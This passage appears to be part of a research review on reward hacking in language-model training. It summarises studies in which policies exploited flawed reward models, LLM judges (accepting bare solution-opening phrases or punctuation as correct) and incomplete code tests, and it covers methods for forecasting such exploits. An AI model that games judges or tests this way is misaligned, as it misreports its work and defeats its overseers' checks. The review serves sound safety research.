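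Pathmanathan and Huang optimized policies using best-of-N, PPO and DPO, a method that trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They used both the original reward model and one retrained on the failures that REFORM found. The two sets of policies produced similarly readable text, and those optimized for the retrained reward were slightly less harmful. But they did not measure whether the policies optimized for the original reward had learned to exploit the failures. Comparing readability and harmfulness can't answer this, because the retraining could have improved the policies in other ways.

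They argue that a reward model won't lead a policy to produce strange text if the base policy doesn't write it. This is correct for best-of-N, which can only select from the base policy's responses. It is less certain for training, because Clay and colleagues found that a graded reward can teach behaviour the base model almost never shows.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. For each proposed explanation, the researchers add the relevant behaviour to the lower-scoring response and remove it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the first change raises the reward and the second lowers it. They then train the explainer to favour explanations that pass.

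On the reward model FsfairX, 48% of the explanations from one version of the explainer passed both tests, compared with 36% for GPT-4o. An explanation can pass even if the effect it describes is small, because passing requires only a change in the right direction.

The researchers applied the method to 50 pairs of responses scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, and identified six possible biases:

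- padding an answer without adding content
- polished or technical wording
- repeating the user's details
- mentioning related topics the user didn't ask about
- firm, decisive language
- precise statements of uncertainty

The last two seem to conflict. The reward model may score each of them higher on different prompts, in which case a single average for confidence could hide both effects.

He and colleagues then fine-tuned RM-Mistral-7B on examples in which the worse response showed one of these biases. Its score on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to such biases, rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Fine-tuning on the same amount of general preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of the improvement did not depend on the discovered biases. On JudgeBiasBench, the targeted data raised the score by 5.5 points and the general data by 1.1, which is better evidence that the discoveries were useful.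 Both benchmarks test only the reward model. He and colleagues don't report training a policy against it, so their results don't show that a policy would exploit any of the six biases.

### An exploit that appeared during training

Training can itself be an effective search for responses that a judge wrongly rewards. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a run in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged a policy's answers by comparing them with reference answers. The run collapsed, with responses shrinking to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence rising sharply. The policy had learned to write only generic phrases that introduce a solution, which the judge often accepted as correct.

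The researchers then tested ten trivial responses, including phrases of this kind and single punctuation marks, on several judges. The table shows how often the judges accepted them on one set of questions covering many subjects.

| Judge | Average over the ten responses | Most effective response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
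| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |

The most effective response differed between judges. An auditor who tested only one of the ten could therefore have badly underestimated a judge's weakness.

Researchers discovered this weakness because a policy exploited it. The reward explains why the policy did so. If a policy solves 30% of its problems and the judge accepts an opening phrase with no solution after it 70% of the time, writing only that phrase raises the average reward by 0.4. The response was probably also easy for the policy to find, since policies often begin a solution with such a phrase and this one only had to learn to stop there. An audit that rewrote complete answers would not have tested a response this short.

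The paper does not report how often the policy wrote such responses before training. It describes one run that collapsed and one that did not, so the judge's weakness alone did not determine the outcome. An auditor who had found the weakness in advance would have been right to warn about it, but could not have predicted which run would exploit it.

### Early signs of rare exploits

An auditor who already knows of an exploit still has to tell whether the policy is starting to use it. While the exploit is rare, counting its uses takes very large samples.

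EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to measure such behaviour by importance sampling. The researchers began the policy's reasoning with a short passage that made an exploit more likely, let the policy continue, and counted the exploits. They weighted each exploit by the probability that the policy would write the passage itself, divided by the probability that the model that supplied the passage would write it. In theory, this gives an unbiased estimate of how often the policy would exploit the task without the supplied passage.

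The passages came from a copy of the policy that the researchers had fine-tuned to produce exploits without reasoning. When they let this copy reason again, it often wrote reasoning that led to an exploit but was still similar in style to the original policy's. They tested the method on programming problems whose automatic checkers each had a known flaw, and used supervised fine-tuning to teach GPT-OSS-20b to exploit such flaws.

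| Training checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |

Early in training, the estimates were too low by a factor of several hundred to 100,000. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell by a factor of 1,000 even though the true rate rose. The weights introduced so much noise that the later estimate was 110%, which is impossible for a probability.

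The estimates were probably low because the method missed accidental exploits. When the researchers examined real exploits at checkpoint 15, the reasoning in 62.5% of the successful ones didn't mention exploiting or bypassing anything, so these seemed to be accidents. The passages the researchers supplied all led to deliberate exploits. An auditor can therefore know exactly which exploit to look for and still greatly underestimate how often it occurs.

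The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. The researchers used the slope over the first few checkpoints to predict which types of exploit would later exceed 10% of responses. Every type that did so had a higher slope than every type that did not (AUROC 1.00). The AUROC was 0.82 with passages from an unrelated fine-tuned model and 0.52, close to chance, with passages from a prompted language model.

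EleutherAI warns that this task was unrealistically easy. Of the ten cases in which exploitation did not emerge, eight came from control models with no training on exploits, so the method mostly had to distinguish models that had learned to exploit from models that had not. In the exploit-trained model, six exploit types emerged and two did not. Random slopes would have ranked those two last about 3.6% of the time, so the result is encouraging but very little evidence.

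The experiment also used no reward. The policy learned from examples of exploits, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning has to discover an exploit and receive a higher reward for it. The result therefore supports monitoring a policy's tendency to exploit, but the experiment didn't test whether the size of an effect on reward predicts that tendency.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for early signs in actual reinforcement learning. They trained several language models on programming problems, using an incomplete set of tests with three exploitable weaknesses. In the main run, the share of solutions passing these tests rose to 86%, while the share passing a complete set peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%.

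At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the policy a solution and asked whether it was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might pass without solving the problem. Two language models scored the answers, and the scores rose before exploitation became frequent. When a checkpoint had high scores but few visible exploits, the policy later exploited the tests often, so the scores helped predict exploitation that the current exploitation rate did not reveal.

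Correcting the reward did not remove the policy's ability to exploit the tests. When the researchers switched to a reward based on the complete tests, exploitation fell, but the policy still scored high on the questions about passing without solving the problem. Exploitation quickly returned when they restored the flawed reward. An auditor who measured only the exploitation rate would have missed the remaining ability. The questions were well suited to programming tests, where a correct solution is clearly different from an accepted one. It is less clear what an auditor should ask about flattery, which a policy may learn without being able to explain why the reward model favours it.
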